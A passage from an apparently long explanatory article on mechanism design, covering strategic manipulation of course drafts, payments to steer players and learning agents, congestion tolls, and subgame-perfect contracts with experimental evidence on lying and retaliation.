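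They also proved that equilibria with advance rankings are proportional up to one good, and that each player values their own items at least half as much as any other player's set without its best item. Both guarantees hold for the snake order as well as strict alternation.

### Taking everything in one turn

Players game a draft by leaving an item for a later turn. A designer can prevent this by giving each player all their turns in a row. In this arrangement, called a serial dictatorship, each player takes everything they are allowed before the next player picks. This makes the mechanism strategy-proof, meaning that honest play is a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other whatever the other players do. According to *Thou Shalt not Pick all Items if Thou are First* (Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023), serial dictatorships with a fixed number of items for each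 place in the order are the only strategy-proof mechanisms that meet certain rather mild conditions.

The designer can compensate later players with more items. In the game with x, y and z, the order B, A, A gives y to B and then x and z to A. Neither player has a reason to pick dishonestly, neither envies the other, and each gets at least half of the total value they place on the items.

Chernulich and Yenmez proved that when at least two players get more than one item each, no picking order is both strategy-proof and envy-free up to one good for all preferences. A designer then has to choose between a draft that players can manipulate and a serial dictatorship that may be unfair to some of them.

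### The Harvard course draft

Budish and Cantillon (2012) compared the two in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, using data from Harvard Business School. In the mid-1990s the school introduced a draft to allocate about 9,000 seats in elective courses to about 900 second-year students each year. Students submit a ranking of courses, and a computer puts the students in a random order, which it reverses after each round. At each turn, the student gets their highest-ranked course that still has a seat and that they don't already have. After ten rounds, students can exchange courses they no longer want for any with free seats, but the computer does not look for swaps between students.

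An example adapted from Budish and Cantillon's 2010 version of *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* shows how students can game the draft. Three students each take two of four courses, and each course has two seats.

| Student | True ranking |
|---|---|
| Ines | finance, marketing, strategy, law |
| Jon | marketing, finance, strategy, law |
| Kim | finance, strategy, law, marketing |

If all three are honest, Ines and Kim fill the finance course in the first round while Jon takes marketing, which leaves him with strategy in the second. If he instead puts finance first, he gets it unless he is last in the first round, and he can still get marketing in the second. If he is last, he gets marketing and strategy, as he would have by being honest. He therefore gains a two-in-three chance of his favourite pair and risks nothing. Ines and Kim are worse off, because each was guaranteed finance under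 honest play and now has a one-in-three chance of missing it.

Students don't need to know much to do this. A student can take their ten favourite courses, move those that will fill up ahead of those that won't, and otherwise keep the true order. Budish and Cantillon proved that, when there are so many students that no single one affects when courses fill, this never leaves a student worse off than reporting their true order. Reordering the popular courses among themselves is riskier, because a student who ranks one popular course above another they prefer may miss the preferred one.

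For the 2005–06 academic year, Budish and Cantillon had students' submitted rankings and a school survey of their favourite courses. They took the top five courses in the survey as honest and filled in the rest from the submitted rankings, which probably understates the gaming. They then simulated what would have happened if everyone had been honest, or if the school had used a serial dictatorship in random order. The results are in their 2011 *Web Appendix for "The Multi-unit Assignment Problem"*. A student who gets all ten favourites has an average rank of 5.5, and higher numbers are worse.

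| Rule | Average rank of courses received | Students who get their favourite course | Students who get all ten favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft with honest rankings | 7.66 | 82.2% | 1.5% |
| Draft as students played it | 7.99 | 63.3% | 2.2% |
| Serial dictatorship with honest rankings | 8.74 | 49.0% | 29.7% |

Gaming worsened the average rank by 0.33 places and kept almost one student in five out of their favourite course. The 0.33 figure depends on how one treats students whose submitted rankings fit neither their survey answers nor a sensible strategy. The loss is 0.19 places if all of these students had changed their minds since the survey, and 0.49 if they had all made strategic mistakes.

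Replacing the draft with a serial dictatorship would have ended the gaming but worsened the average rank by another 0.75 places. Budish and Cantillon attribute this to "callousness". A student near the front of the line chooses all ten courses before those further back choose any, and may use the last few picks on courses that one of them wants most. Callousness also explains why the order A, A, B, B has the lowest total of the three in the four-item table, since A's second pick is B's favourite a quarter of the time.

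A serial dictatorship can leave students worse off on average than an honest draft, even if they don't mind risk and all have the same chance of being first. Suppose that the most popular courses are equally in demand, that students differ in which of them they like best, and that there are enough seats for everyone to have two. In an honest draft, all students get their two favourites. In a serial dictatorship, some get four of these courses and others get none. The losses outweigh the gains, because the unlucky students lose their first and second favourites while the lucky ones gain only their third and fourth.

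These results don't show that a draft always beats a serial dictatorship. Harvard's students needed ten courses each, so a serial dictatorship would give those at the front of the line many chances to take courses that others wanted more. If each student needed only one course, the draft and the serial dictatorship would be the same.

### A computer that games the draft for everyone

Budish and Cantillon's proposed replacement, the proxy draft, keeps the turns but has a computer choose for the students. Students report their true rankings, and the computer draws the order and then plays the draft strategically for each student. It goes down the student's ranking, skips courses the student cannot get, and assigns each of the others to the latest free turn before the course fills up.

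To do this, the computer needs the time at which each course will fill, which depends on the lists it submits for the other students. It first runs the draft with the students' true rankings and records when each course fills. It then works out the best list for each student given those times and runs the draft again, repeating this until the times stop changing. Sometimes they do not settle, and the computer then changes them slightly at random and continues. With the Harvard data, the procedure always found a solution, usually within a few tries.

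In a large class, one student's report has almost no effect on when courses fill, so students can do no better than to report honestly. The computer also avoids mistakes that students make, because it has the order of turns and the times when courses fill, while students have to guess both.

Budish and Cantillon tested the proxy draft on the Harvard preferences with 100 random orders. It did better than the draft as students had played it, but not as well as an honest draft, because the computer still uses many students' early picks on popular courses. If students care only about the average rank of their courses, 60% would prefer the proxy draft and 39% the draft as played.

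### How to tell that players are gaming the order

A designer can rarely detect gaming from picks alone and needs something to compare them with, such as a survey that has no effect on who gets what. If players rank popular items higher in the draft than in the survey, or if those items run out sooner than the survey predicts, players are probably gaming the order. However, some may have changed their minds. Budish and Cantillon attribute 183 discrepancies in the Harvard data to such changes, mostly courses that students had named in the survey and then left off their lists.

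The designer should look hardest for gaming where preferences partly overlap. If everyone ranks the courses the same way, nobody can count on others overlooking their favourite and pick it up late, so honesty is an equilibrium of the Harvard draft. Honesty is also an equilibrium if all the courses that fill up are equally popular and everyone prefers them to the rest. A player benefits from gaming when their favourite is less popular than their second choice, as Jon's was.

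Another sign is that players want to swap afterwards. Suppose Ines has a seat in law and Jon has one in strategy, but each prefers the other's. If both picked honestly, strategy was already full when Ines took law, so Jon picked before her. By the same reasoning, law was already full when Jon took strategy, so Ines picked before him. These can't both be true, so at least one of them picked dishonestly or has since changed their mind.

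In the 2010 version of their study, Budish and Cantillon found trades involving 84% of students and 15% of seats that would have left nobody worse off. But players may have been dishonest even when no such trades exist. After A's trick in the game with x, y and z, for example, A holds the two items that A likes best and has no reason to swap either for z.

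## Paying players to act differently

A designer sometimes cannot change the order of moves or any other rule of the game. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the examples of a network manager who cannot change the communication protocol and a broker who cannot change how an auction house sells its goods. Designers in this position cannot fine players or forbid actions, but they can promise players money if certain outcomes occur.

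### Promises that cost nothing

In the game with a fast and a slow provider, two users who choose at the same time may pick the same one. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's scheme, a designer promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both pick the fast provider, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both pick the slow one.

| User 1 picks | User 2 picks | User 1's payoff | User 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | fast | 3 + 10 = 13 | 3 |
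| fast | slow | 6 | 4 |
| slow | fast | 4 | 6 |
| slow | slow | 2 | 2 + 10 = 12 |

User 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever user 2 does, and user 2 does better with the slow one whatever user 1 does. They therefore choose different providers, which gives the best possible total, and the designer pays nothing because neither of the outcomes it promised to pay for occurs. This prediction requires only that the users avoid dominated strategies, meaning those that another strategy always matches and sometimes beats, so they don't have to guess each other's plans.

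The designer must be able to see which provider each user picked, and the users must believe that the designer would pay. If both did pick the fast provider, the designer would rather keep the 10, so without a contract, a deposit or a reputation to protect, the promise is not credible, like B's threat in the picking game.

Much smaller promises, 1 to user 1 and 4 to user 2, would be just enough. User 1 prefers the slow provider only when user 2 is at the fast one, and then only by 1. User 2 prefers the fast provider only when user 1 is at the slow one, and then by 4. The smaller promises are also safer if the users can make side deals. With promises of 10, the users get 16 between them if both pick the fast provider, compared with 10 if they split up, so they could agree to do that and share the designer's money. With promises of 1 and 4, they would get only 7 together at the fast provider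 or 8 at the slow one.

### The price of an outcome

Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the least a designer must pay to make an outcome z dominant is

cost(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff, zᵢ is the choice the designer wants from player i, z₋ᵢ is the choices the designer wants from everyone else, and x ranges over player i's options. The cost is therefore the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by deviating alone.

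The designer must promise each player enough money to make the desired choice at least as good as every other choice, whatever the others do. If the others do as the designer wants, the promise must cover the most the player could gain by deviating, and the designer will have to pay this amount. If the others do something else, the promise can be as large as necessary, because the others also have dominant strategies and so these cases never arise. Promising money for undesired choices would only make them more attractive.

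| Desired outcome | User 1's largest gain from deviating | User 2's largest gain from deviating | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, fast | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Slow, slow | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A designer can bring about an outcome without paying anything exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, since no player then gains by deviating alone. A designer whose promises the players believe can therefore move them from a bad equilibrium to a good one for free. In the machine game, 100 players can get stuck sharing a machine that costs 100 even though another costs 1.01, because a player who switched alone would pay 1.01 instead of a share of 1. If the designer promises 0.01 to anyone who ends up alone on the cheap machine, nobody can lose by choosing it. All 100 players then choose it, and since nobody is alone there, the designer pays nothing.

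Paying players to reach an outcome that is not an equilibrium can be expensive. In *Golden Balls*, two contestants get $50,000 each if both split, but either could gain another $50,000 by stealing instead. If they care only about their own winnings, getting both to split would cost the designer $100,000, as much as the prize itself.

A designer may also object that the outcome (fast, slow) always favours user 1. The designer could instead toss a coin and tell each user which provider to pick. This would give both users an average of 5, compared with 3.6 in the equilibrium where they randomize independently. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that the designer can use such a device to bring about any equilibrium of this kind at no cost.

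The formula is easy to compute for a single outcome. If several outcomes are acceptable, the cost of the cheapest one is an upper limit, and the designer may pay less by leaving the choice among them open. *Game Implementation* (Chen, Haydn and colleagues, 2022) proved that finding the cheapest promises for a set of outcomes is NP-hard, even with two players and a budget of zero. The designer must choose which desired strategy should dominate each undesired one, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Monderer and Tennenholtz had claimed a similar result, but their proof contained an error.

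### Players who learn

Players who meet every day may adjust to what has worked in the past instead of finding dominant strategies. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies how a designer can pay such players over many rounds of the same game.

Zhang and colleagues measure how well players learn by their regret, which is the payoff a player would have got from playing the best single strategy in every round, minus what the player actually got. Suppose one user picks the slow provider in all 100 rounds, while the other picks the fast one in 60 rounds and the slow one in 40. The first user gets 60 × 4 + 40 × 2 = 320. Always picking the fast provider would have given 60 × 3 + 40 × 6 = 420, so the user's regret is 100. Zhang and colleagues assume only that each player's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many learning algorithms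 guarantee this, typically with total regret that grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, T.

Learners can still settle on a bad equilibrium, because a player who is already making a best reply has no regret. The promises described above may not be enough to change this, since they can leave a player indifferent between the desired choice and another one. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a small bonus. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the designer pays α to each player who makes the desired choice, plus 1 if any other player does not make theirs. The desired choice is then better than any other by at least α, whatever the others do.

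Every departure from the desired choice now adds at least α to a player's regret. If the players' combined regret averages ε per round, departures can occur in at most a fraction ε/α of rounds. The designer pays the bonus α in almost every round and the extra 1 only after a departure, so each player gets at most about α + ε/α per round. A larger bonus makes departures rarer but costs more when everyone complies. Setting α to √ε makes the two terms equal and limits the average payment to about 2√ε.

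If combined regret is √T, then after 10,000 rounds ε is 0.01, the bonus is 0.1, and each player gets at most about 0.2 per round. After 100 million rounds, the per-round limit falls to about 0.02, but the limit on total payments rises from about 2,000 to 2 million per player. These figures leave out constants that depend on the game.

No fixed total budget would be enough. Suppose two players follow an old convention and the designer wants them to adopt a better one, which is also an equilibrium. The players can keep to the old convention in any round where the payments leave it an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues show that in any other round, the players can respond in a way that costs the designer more than ½. A budget of 100 therefore runs out after at most 200 such rounds. The players can then return to the old convention for good, and their regret stays within the limit.

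### When the designer sees only the moves

In a game tree, a strategy includes replies to moves that never happen. A designer can sometimes see whole strategies, for example if players submit programs to a platform. Zhang and colleagues show that steering then works much as before, with a fixed cap on each payment. But most designers see only the moves players actually make.

Zhang and colleagues use a version of the stag hunt, a game about cooperation, to show why this is harder. There are three hunters, and in each round one of four equally likely situations occurs. In each of the first three, a different hunter hunts alone and gets ½ for choosing hare and 0 for choosing stag. In the fourth, the hunters choose one after another, starting with one picked at random. If all choose stag, each gets 1, but as soon as anyone chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets 0. The hunters cannot tell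 which situation they are in, so each has only one information set.

If everyone hunts stag, each gets ¼ per round on average. If everyone hunts hare, each gets ⅛. Both are equilibria, and a hunter who is alone in switching from hare to stag loses ⅛ per round. To make up for this loss, the designer could pay ½ whenever a lone hunter chooses stag. But the designer would have to keep paying in three rounds out of four after everyone had switched to stag, and if the payments stopped, the hunters might go back to hare.

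The designer could instead reward a hunter who opens the joint hunt with stag when the next hunter replies with hare. This never happens once everyone hunts stag, so the payments would stop by themselves. But when the others hunt hare, a hunter is in this position in only one round out of 12, so the reward has to be at least 1.5 to make up for an average loss of ⅛. With n hunters it has to be at least n/2, which is 50 for 100 hunters. A designer who saw whole strategies could pay slightly more than ⅛ in every round to anyone who planned to hunt stag while someone else planned to hunt hare.

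So for any fixed cap on single payments, there is a stag hunt large enough that the designer cannot steer the players. Steering is still possible if the cap grows in proportion to T^(1/8), where T is the number of rounds. The designer then pays a small bonus when everyone has followed the plan, and a large sum to those who followed it when someone else did not. The table shows how quickly the guaranteed limits shrink, both for average payments and for departures from the plan.

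| What the designer sees | Desired equilibrium | Limits shrink as | Rounds needed to halve them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole strategies | Known in advance | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Whole strategies | Computed during play | T^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| Only the moves | Known in advance | T^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |

If the desired equilibrium requires players to randomize, payments alone may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that the designer then also needs to give the players advice, such as the coin toss used to tell each user which provider to pick.

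In experiments, the players learned faster than the guaranteed rate. Zhang and colleagues tested the method that relies only on observing moves in four small games: a three-player version of poker, a game in which a smuggler can bribe a sheriff, a version of Battleship, and a contest between two drivers for ride requests. They issued no payments in the first ten rounds. In most cases, a fixed payment cap of 8 or less was enough to bring the players to the exact equilibrium, and higher caps worked faster but cost more. All the players were software using the same learning algorithm, and the designer knew their payoffs and had computed the equilibrium beforehand, so we can infer little from these experiments about how people would respond.

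### When the designer does not know the payoffs

The analyst who estimated payoffs from store openings needed two groups of towns in which incumbents behaved differently. A designer who can pay players can create such differences on purpose. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why the designer can't measure the difference in payoffs between two options by raising the payment for one until a learning player switches to it. Learning players respond to the whole history of payments, so they may switch long after the payment has exceeded that difference. A player who has done better than any fixed strategy would have done can also choose badly for many rounds before having any regret.

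In their solution, the designer tries to minimize the player's total of payoff and payment, while the player tries to raise it. Suppose the fast provider is worth 2 more to a user than the slow one. If the designer offers 1 for picking the slow provider, the user mostly picks the fast one, so the designer can raise the offer without having to pay it often. If the designer offers 3, the user switches to the slow provider and the designer lowers the offer. Over many rounds the offer averages about 2, so the designer can learn the difference from the average, though not from any single response. With several players, the designer sends signals that separate the rounds used to learn about each of them.

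The designer needs about four times as many rounds to halve the error in the estimates. The number of rounds also grows as a power of the number of possible combinations of choices, which is 1,024 for ten players with two options each. After learning the payoffs, the designer can steer the players almost as well as one who knew the payoffs from the start, and the shortfall shrinks as T^(−1/4).

This method applies to games in which everyone chooses at once. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends it to game trees. The designer knows the tree but not the payoffs, and sees only how each round ends. By alternating between learning, computing the best equilibrium and steering, the designer can make departures from the plan shrink as T^(−1/4) and average payments as T^(−1/8). Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open how to compute the equilibrium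 during play in a game tree when the designer sees only the moves.

No such method can reveal everything, because players' choices depend only on differences between their own options. A designer can learn that user 1 would gain 1 by leaving the fast provider when user 2 is there. But user 1 loses 3 when user 2 arrives at the fast provider, and no payment to user 1 can reveal this loss, because user 1 doesn't control where user 2 goes. A designer who wants the largest total payoff needs to know about such losses and must learn about them another way, such as by measuring delays.

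### Charging for harm to others

Designers who can also charge players can change behaviour more cheaply. In the picking game, a designer who can only give rewards has to pay A at least 1 to open with x. A designer who can also charge fees can set one for opening with y, which keeps A from doing so, and nobody ever pays it.

When many players interfere with each other, the designer can charge each of them for the harm they do to the others. Suppose ten drivers value their time at $1 a minute and choose between a narrow road, where the trip takes 1 minute for each driver on it, and a wide road, where it always takes 12 minutes. They all take the narrow road and spend 10 minutes each, or 100 minutes in total. The lowest possible total is 84 minutes, with six drivers spending 6 minutes each on the narrow road and four spending 12 minutes each on the wide one.

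Each driver on the narrow road delays every other driver there by a minute. A toll equal to this harm would be $5 each with six drivers and $6 each with seven. The sixth driver would then face a cost of 6 + 5 = 11, less than the 12 for the wide road, while a seventh would face 7 + 6 = 13, so six drivers take the narrow road. The sixth driver raises the total time spent there from 25 to 36 minutes, an increase equal to the cost of 11 that this driver faces. With the toll, drivers who care only about their own costs make the same comparison as a designer who cares about everyone's.

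In a real network, the right tolls depend on where the traffic will settle, which depends on the tolls. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the operator repeatedly measure the harm at current traffic levels and move each toll a small step towards it, adjusting tolls more slowly than drivers adjust their routes. For roads, the operator needs to know only the traffic on each road and the rate at which delays grow with traffic. If the tolls and the traffic both settle, the tolls equal the harm and the total cost is as low as possible.

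However, the incentives may not settle. For road networks, Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence only for tolls that start close enough to their final values. The proof also assumes that each set of tolls leads to a single equilibrium, and it treats traffic as a continuous flow, so it does not cover a small number of drivers.

### Efficiency, consent and a balanced budget

The toll saves 16 minutes in total but makes every driver worse off if the operator keeps the money. Costs rise from 10 to 11 on the narrow road and to 12 on the wide road, so the drivers would all vote against it. The operator can win their support by returning the $30 it collects, $3 to each driver, which lowers their costs to 8 and 9.

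But if the operator always shares out whatever it collects, each driver's choice affects the refund. With a seventh driver on the narrow road, the toll would be $6 and the operator would collect $42, or $4.20 per driver. The seventh driver's cost would be 7 + 6 − 4.20 = 8.80, less than the 9 for staying on the wide road. Seven drivers end up on the narrow road, and the total travel time rises to 85 minutes.

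The operator can avoid this by fixing the toll at $5.40 and splitting each driver's toll among the other nine, at 60 cents each. A driver's refund then depends only on what the others do. A seventh driver would not join the narrow road, since 7 + 5.40 is more than 12. Every driver has a cost of 8.40, the total time returns to 84 minutes, and the operator's budget balances whatever the drivers do.

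Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, show that a designer can combine these three aims in a broad class of games. In these games, called concave, each player chooses a number, such as a price or a quantity, and each further increase in that number adds less to the player's payoff than the one before. In one of their examples, the two players' payoffs are

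f₁ = −(x₁ − 4)² − x₂² + 2x₁x₂

f₂ = −(x₂ − 4)² − 2x₁x₂

Without payments, the equilibrium is x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, with payoffs of 0 and −16. The sum of the payoffs is largest at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, where they are 12 and −20, so player 2 would refuse this change without compensation. At that point, a small increase in x₁ harms player 2 at a rate of 4 per unit, and a small increase in x₂ benefits player 1 at the same rate. A payment of 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 16 from player 1 to player 2 matches these rates and makes x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2 the new equilibrium. Player 1 then pays 8, and the players end up with 4 and −12. Both are better off by 4, and the designer neither gains nor loses money. The designer can divide the total gain of 8 differently by changing the constant 16.

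Yan and colleagues also allow the designer to have other aims, such as reducing pollution or giving some players' payoffs more weight. With three or more players, the designer can reach the best outcome by its own standard, as long as the players' total payoff there is at least as high as in the original equilibrium. Having only two players adds a restriction, because any payment that changes one player's incentives comes from the other. In the best outcome the designer can reach, a small change in at least one player's action must leave the total payoff unchanged.

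Giving one player much more weight can leave nobody better off, which Yan and colleagues call the agent priority paradox. The total payoff in the designer's favourite outcome may then be no higher than before, so there is no gain to share. This happens because the weights apply to payoffs before any payments. A designer who wants to help one player can avoid the problem by choosing the outcome with the largest total and giving that player most of the gain.

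The guarantee that nobody loses covers only the players. In one simulation, Yan and colleagues gave four competing firms different weights, and the payments led all four to raise their prices, one of them from 3.26 to 4.23. Once the payments were counted, no firm's profit fell, but the customers, who were not players in the game, paid more.

The result also depends on strong assumptions. Payoffs must change smoothly with the players' choices, and both the total payoff and the designer's measure of welfare must be strictly concave, so the result does not cover games with a limited set of options. The designer has to see every choice and know how it affects each player's payoff. Players are assumed to adjust their choices gradually to raise their current payoffs, without anticipating how the designer will respond. They are sure to be no worse off only once play has settled, and may lose before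 then.

When players have private information, the three aims can be incompatible, and Yan and colleagues note that earlier work has proved this for certain classes of games. For example, suppose a seller values an item at 6 and a buyer values it at 10, but the designer knows neither value. If the designer charges players for harm and pays them for benefits, the buyer pays the 6 that the seller loses, and the seller receives the 10 that the buyer gains. Neither can improve their own price by misstating their value, but the designer loses 4. An entry fee of 2 from each would cover the loss, but a buyer who valued the item at 7 would gain only 1 from the trade and so would stay away.

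## Getting the truth about facts only the parties know

Trade is easier to arrange when the buyer and the seller both know what the item is worth, even if the designer does not. Suppose a seller builds a machine for one particular buyer. It is worth 14 to the buyer if it turns out well and 10 if it doesn't, and both of them can tell which once it is finished. They want a contract that sets the price equal to that value, so that the seller has a reason to build a good machine. But a court cannot judge the quality, so the buyer would always claim that the machine was poor and the seller that it was good. Economists call such facts observable but not verifiable.

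The contract also has to discourage false complaints. If it only fined the buyer whenever the seller complained, the seller would complain about every price below 14.

### An offer that only a liar accepts

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, showed how to do this with a game of at most three stages. For the machine, the rules could be as follows:

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". After "high", the buyer pays 14 and the game ends.
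2. After "low", the seller can accept a price of 10, which also ends the game, or challenge the announcement.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can then buy the machine for 6. If the buyer accepts, the third party passes the fine on to the seller. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the machine.

We can solve this game backwards. At the last move the buyer has already paid the fine, so it no longer affects the choice. Buying gives the buyer the machine's value minus 6, and refusing gives half its value on average. Buying is therefore better if the machine is worth more than 12.

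| Machine's value | Buyer's payoff from buying | Buyer's payoff from refusing | Seller's payoff from challenging | Seller's payoff from not challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 | 7 − 9 = −2 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 − 9 − 6 = −5 | 5 − 9 = −4 | at most 5 − 9 = −4 | 10 |

The seller challenges "low" only if the machine is good. A buyer with a good machine gets 0 by being honest and −1 by lying. A buyer with a poor machine gets 0 by being honest and −4 by announcing "high". Honesty is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, so nobody pays a fine. The fine has to be more than 8, since a lying buyer ends up with 14 − 6 = 8 minus the fine.

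The order of moves is essential here. Eric Maskin proved that no mechanism can produce this pricing rule in all of its Nash equilibria. Suppose some strategies are an equilibrium when the machine is poor and lead to a sale at 10. If the machine is good, the buyer finds a sale at 10 even more attractive relative to the alternatives, and the seller cares only about the money. Neither gains by switching, so the same strategies are still an equilibrium and the seller gets 10 for a good machine. In the game above, the buyer can support this outcome by always announcing "low" and planning to refuse the offer of 6, which makes a challenge too expensive. But this threat is not credible, because with a good machine the buyer would give up 8 to get 7.

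Moore and Repullo found that if there is at least one private good, such as money, a designer can use a game played in stages to carry out almost any rule that links outcomes to facts the players all know. Under quite reasonable conditions, two players are enough. If both players have preferences to reveal, they can play the game twice, with the roles reversed the second time.

This was a problem for economists who explain the ownership of firms by saying that people can't write contracts about unverifiable facts. In 1999 Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that mechanisms like this one make such contracts possible, but hardly anyone uses these mechanisms.

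### How a small doubt undoes the argument

One possible reason is that the parties are never certain of the facts. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012), Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues used the machine example to show that even a tiny doubt matters. Suppose good and poor machines are equally common, the buyer's inspection is wrong once in 10,000 times, and the seller's is wrong about once in 100.

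If honesty were an equilibrium, a seller who had found the machine good and then heard "low" would conclude that the buyer had found it poor. One of the inspections must be wrong, and by Bayes' rule there is about a 99.5% chance that it is the seller's and the machine is poor. The seller also expects a buyer who thinks the machine is poor to refuse the offer of 6, so the seller doesn't challenge. But then a buyer with a good machine can announce "low", pay 10 and gain 4.

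The backward argument fails at the seller's decision to challenge. A seller who is certain that the machine is good knows that "low" is a lie, but one with even the slightest doubt treats "low" as evidence about the machine. Aghion and colleagues proved that even if the players can randomize, no equilibrium in this example comes close to full honesty, however rare the errors are.

Doubt can also bring back the bad equilibrium. Suppose that when the inspections disagree, the machine is usually poor. Then, in one sequential equilibrium, the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would assume that the seller's inspection had found the machine poor, and would refuse the offer. Consistency allows this belief because challenges never happen in this equilibrium. The threat to refuse is now credible because, given this belief, the buyer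 would prefer to carry it out.

Aghion and colleagues proved that every mechanism with a finite number of strategies has this problem if it relies on subgame perfection to carry out a rule that fails Maskin's condition. In each such mechanism, some arbitrarily small doubt creates a bad equilibrium.

*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, replies that players typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, so some patterns of doubt are unrealistic. This is a good reply to the second example, where the buyer trusts the seller's inspection more than their own, but it does not help with the first, where the buyer is already much better informed than the seller.

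### Buyers who expected unfair challenges

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar mechanism with 348 students at the University of Melbourne. Each student played 20 rounds as either a buyer or a seller, changing partners every round. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the rules were meant to set the price at half its value. The buyer announced "high" or "low", and the seller could challenge the announcement. A challenge cost the buyer 25. The buyer could then buy the good for 25 after announcing "low" or for 75 after announcing "high". If the buyer refused, there was no trade and the seller lost 25 too. Unlike in the machine example, sellers could challenge "high" as well as "low", although they had no reason to challenge "high".

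In the ten rounds where both players knew the value for certain, the last two stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4% of lies and less than 5% of honest announcements. Buyers accepted the offer more than 90% of the time after lying and always refused it after telling the truth. But buyers whose good was worth 70 falsely announced "low" 30.8% of the time overall, and about a quarter of the time in the last four rounds.

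To find out why, the researchers ran a follow-up experiment in which 90 participants played 30 or 40 rounds and buyers could earn money by accurately predicting challenges. When the good is worth 70, an honest buyer gets 35 if the seller accepts and loses 25 if the seller challenges. A lying buyer gets 60 if the seller accepts and 20 if the seller challenges. The table shows the average payoff from honesty and from lying, given how often sellers actually challenged and how often buyers expected them to.

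| | Honest "high" challenged | Lie challenged | Value of honesty | Value of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' actual behaviour | 9.1% | 85.0% | 29.5 | 26.0 |
| Buyers' average belief | 30.4% | 58.7% | 16.8 | 36.5 |

Honesty paid slightly more than lying, but a buyer with average beliefs would have expected to gain about 20 by lying. In 72.7% of the cases where buyers told the truth, their own predictions implied that lying would have paid more. Much of the honesty seems to have come from a dislike of lying rather than from the mechanism. Some buyers also could not learn from experience, because a buyer who always lies never finds out how rarely sellers challenge truthful reports.

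In the other ten rounds of the main experiment, each player saw a separate signal of the good's value that was wrong 5% or 10% of the time, and lying became more common.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Buyers who announce "low" after a high signal | Challenges to "low" by sellers with a high signal | Challenges to "low" by sellers with a low signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
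| 5% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
| 10% | 52.2% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

In separate sessions where signals were wrong only 1% of the time, buyers lied about as often as when signals were wrong 5% of the time. As the theory predicted, a little doubt did a lot of harm, but lying was still unprofitable because sellers continued to challenge most lies. Buyers overestimated their chances of lying unchallenged.

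Challenges to honest buyers rose because a challenge can lead the buyer to think the good is worth more. The two signals were equally reliable, so an honest buyer who is challenged after announcing "low" may conclude that the seller saw a high signal. The good is then equally likely to be worth 70 or 20, or 45 on average, so the offer of 25 is attractive. A seller who foresees this can profit by challenging honest announcements.

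Aghion and colleagues also tried a version in which sellers could not challenge "high", so buyers could announce it without fear. When participants played this version in the second half of a session, buyers lied only 7.1% of the time with full information and 27.0% with 10% errors. This is strong evidence that fear of unfair challenges caused much of the lying. But a designer can remove these challenges only in simple cases, such as when only one party's preferences depend on the unverifiable fact.

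### Retaliation against fair challenges

Quality often varies by degrees, so buyers can tell small lies about it. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) found that large fines lead people to retaliate even against justified challenges. In the experiment reported in an earlier version of the study, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), sellers could make a costly effort to raise the good's value. Buyers then typically understated the value slightly, and sellers rarely challenged them. When sellers did challenge, buyers refused the offer about 80% of the time, so there was no trade and both sides paid large fines.

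A buyer who is challenged over a small lie can punish the seller cheaply by refusing to buy. Suppose a buyer announces 180 for a good worth 200 and, after a challenge, can buy it for 185. By refusing, the buyer gives up only 15, but the seller loses the sale and has to pay a fine. Random mistakes cannot explain the refusals, because buyers would then also have accepted many offers they should have refused. A questionnaire filled in two weeks earlier also points to retaliation, since buyers with a stronger tendency to return unkindness told more small lies.

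Retaliation was much more expensive in the 2018 experiment. A lying buyer who refused the offer gave up 45 to make the seller lose 75, or 60 cents per dollar of damage. Estimates based on the data of Fehr and colleagues suggest that people would give up between 17 and 46 cents. Aghion and colleagues had chosen the numbers to make retaliation unlikely, so their buyers' good behaviour after a challenge may not carry over to contracts where small lies are possible.

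Lower fines did not solve the problem. With a fine that was much smaller but still large enough in theory, buyers told the truth only 34.5% of the time and refused 65% of the offers that followed small lies. Some buyers told very large lies, perhaps because they expected a challenge whatever they announced and wanted the lowest possible offer price. When given the choice, only 36% of pairs used this version of the mechanism.

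### Repairs

Fehr and colleagues then extended the theory to include people's desire to return kindness and unkindness, and used it to design a new mechanism, which they call the retaliatory-seller mechanism in the study's online appendix. It achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency in their experiments.

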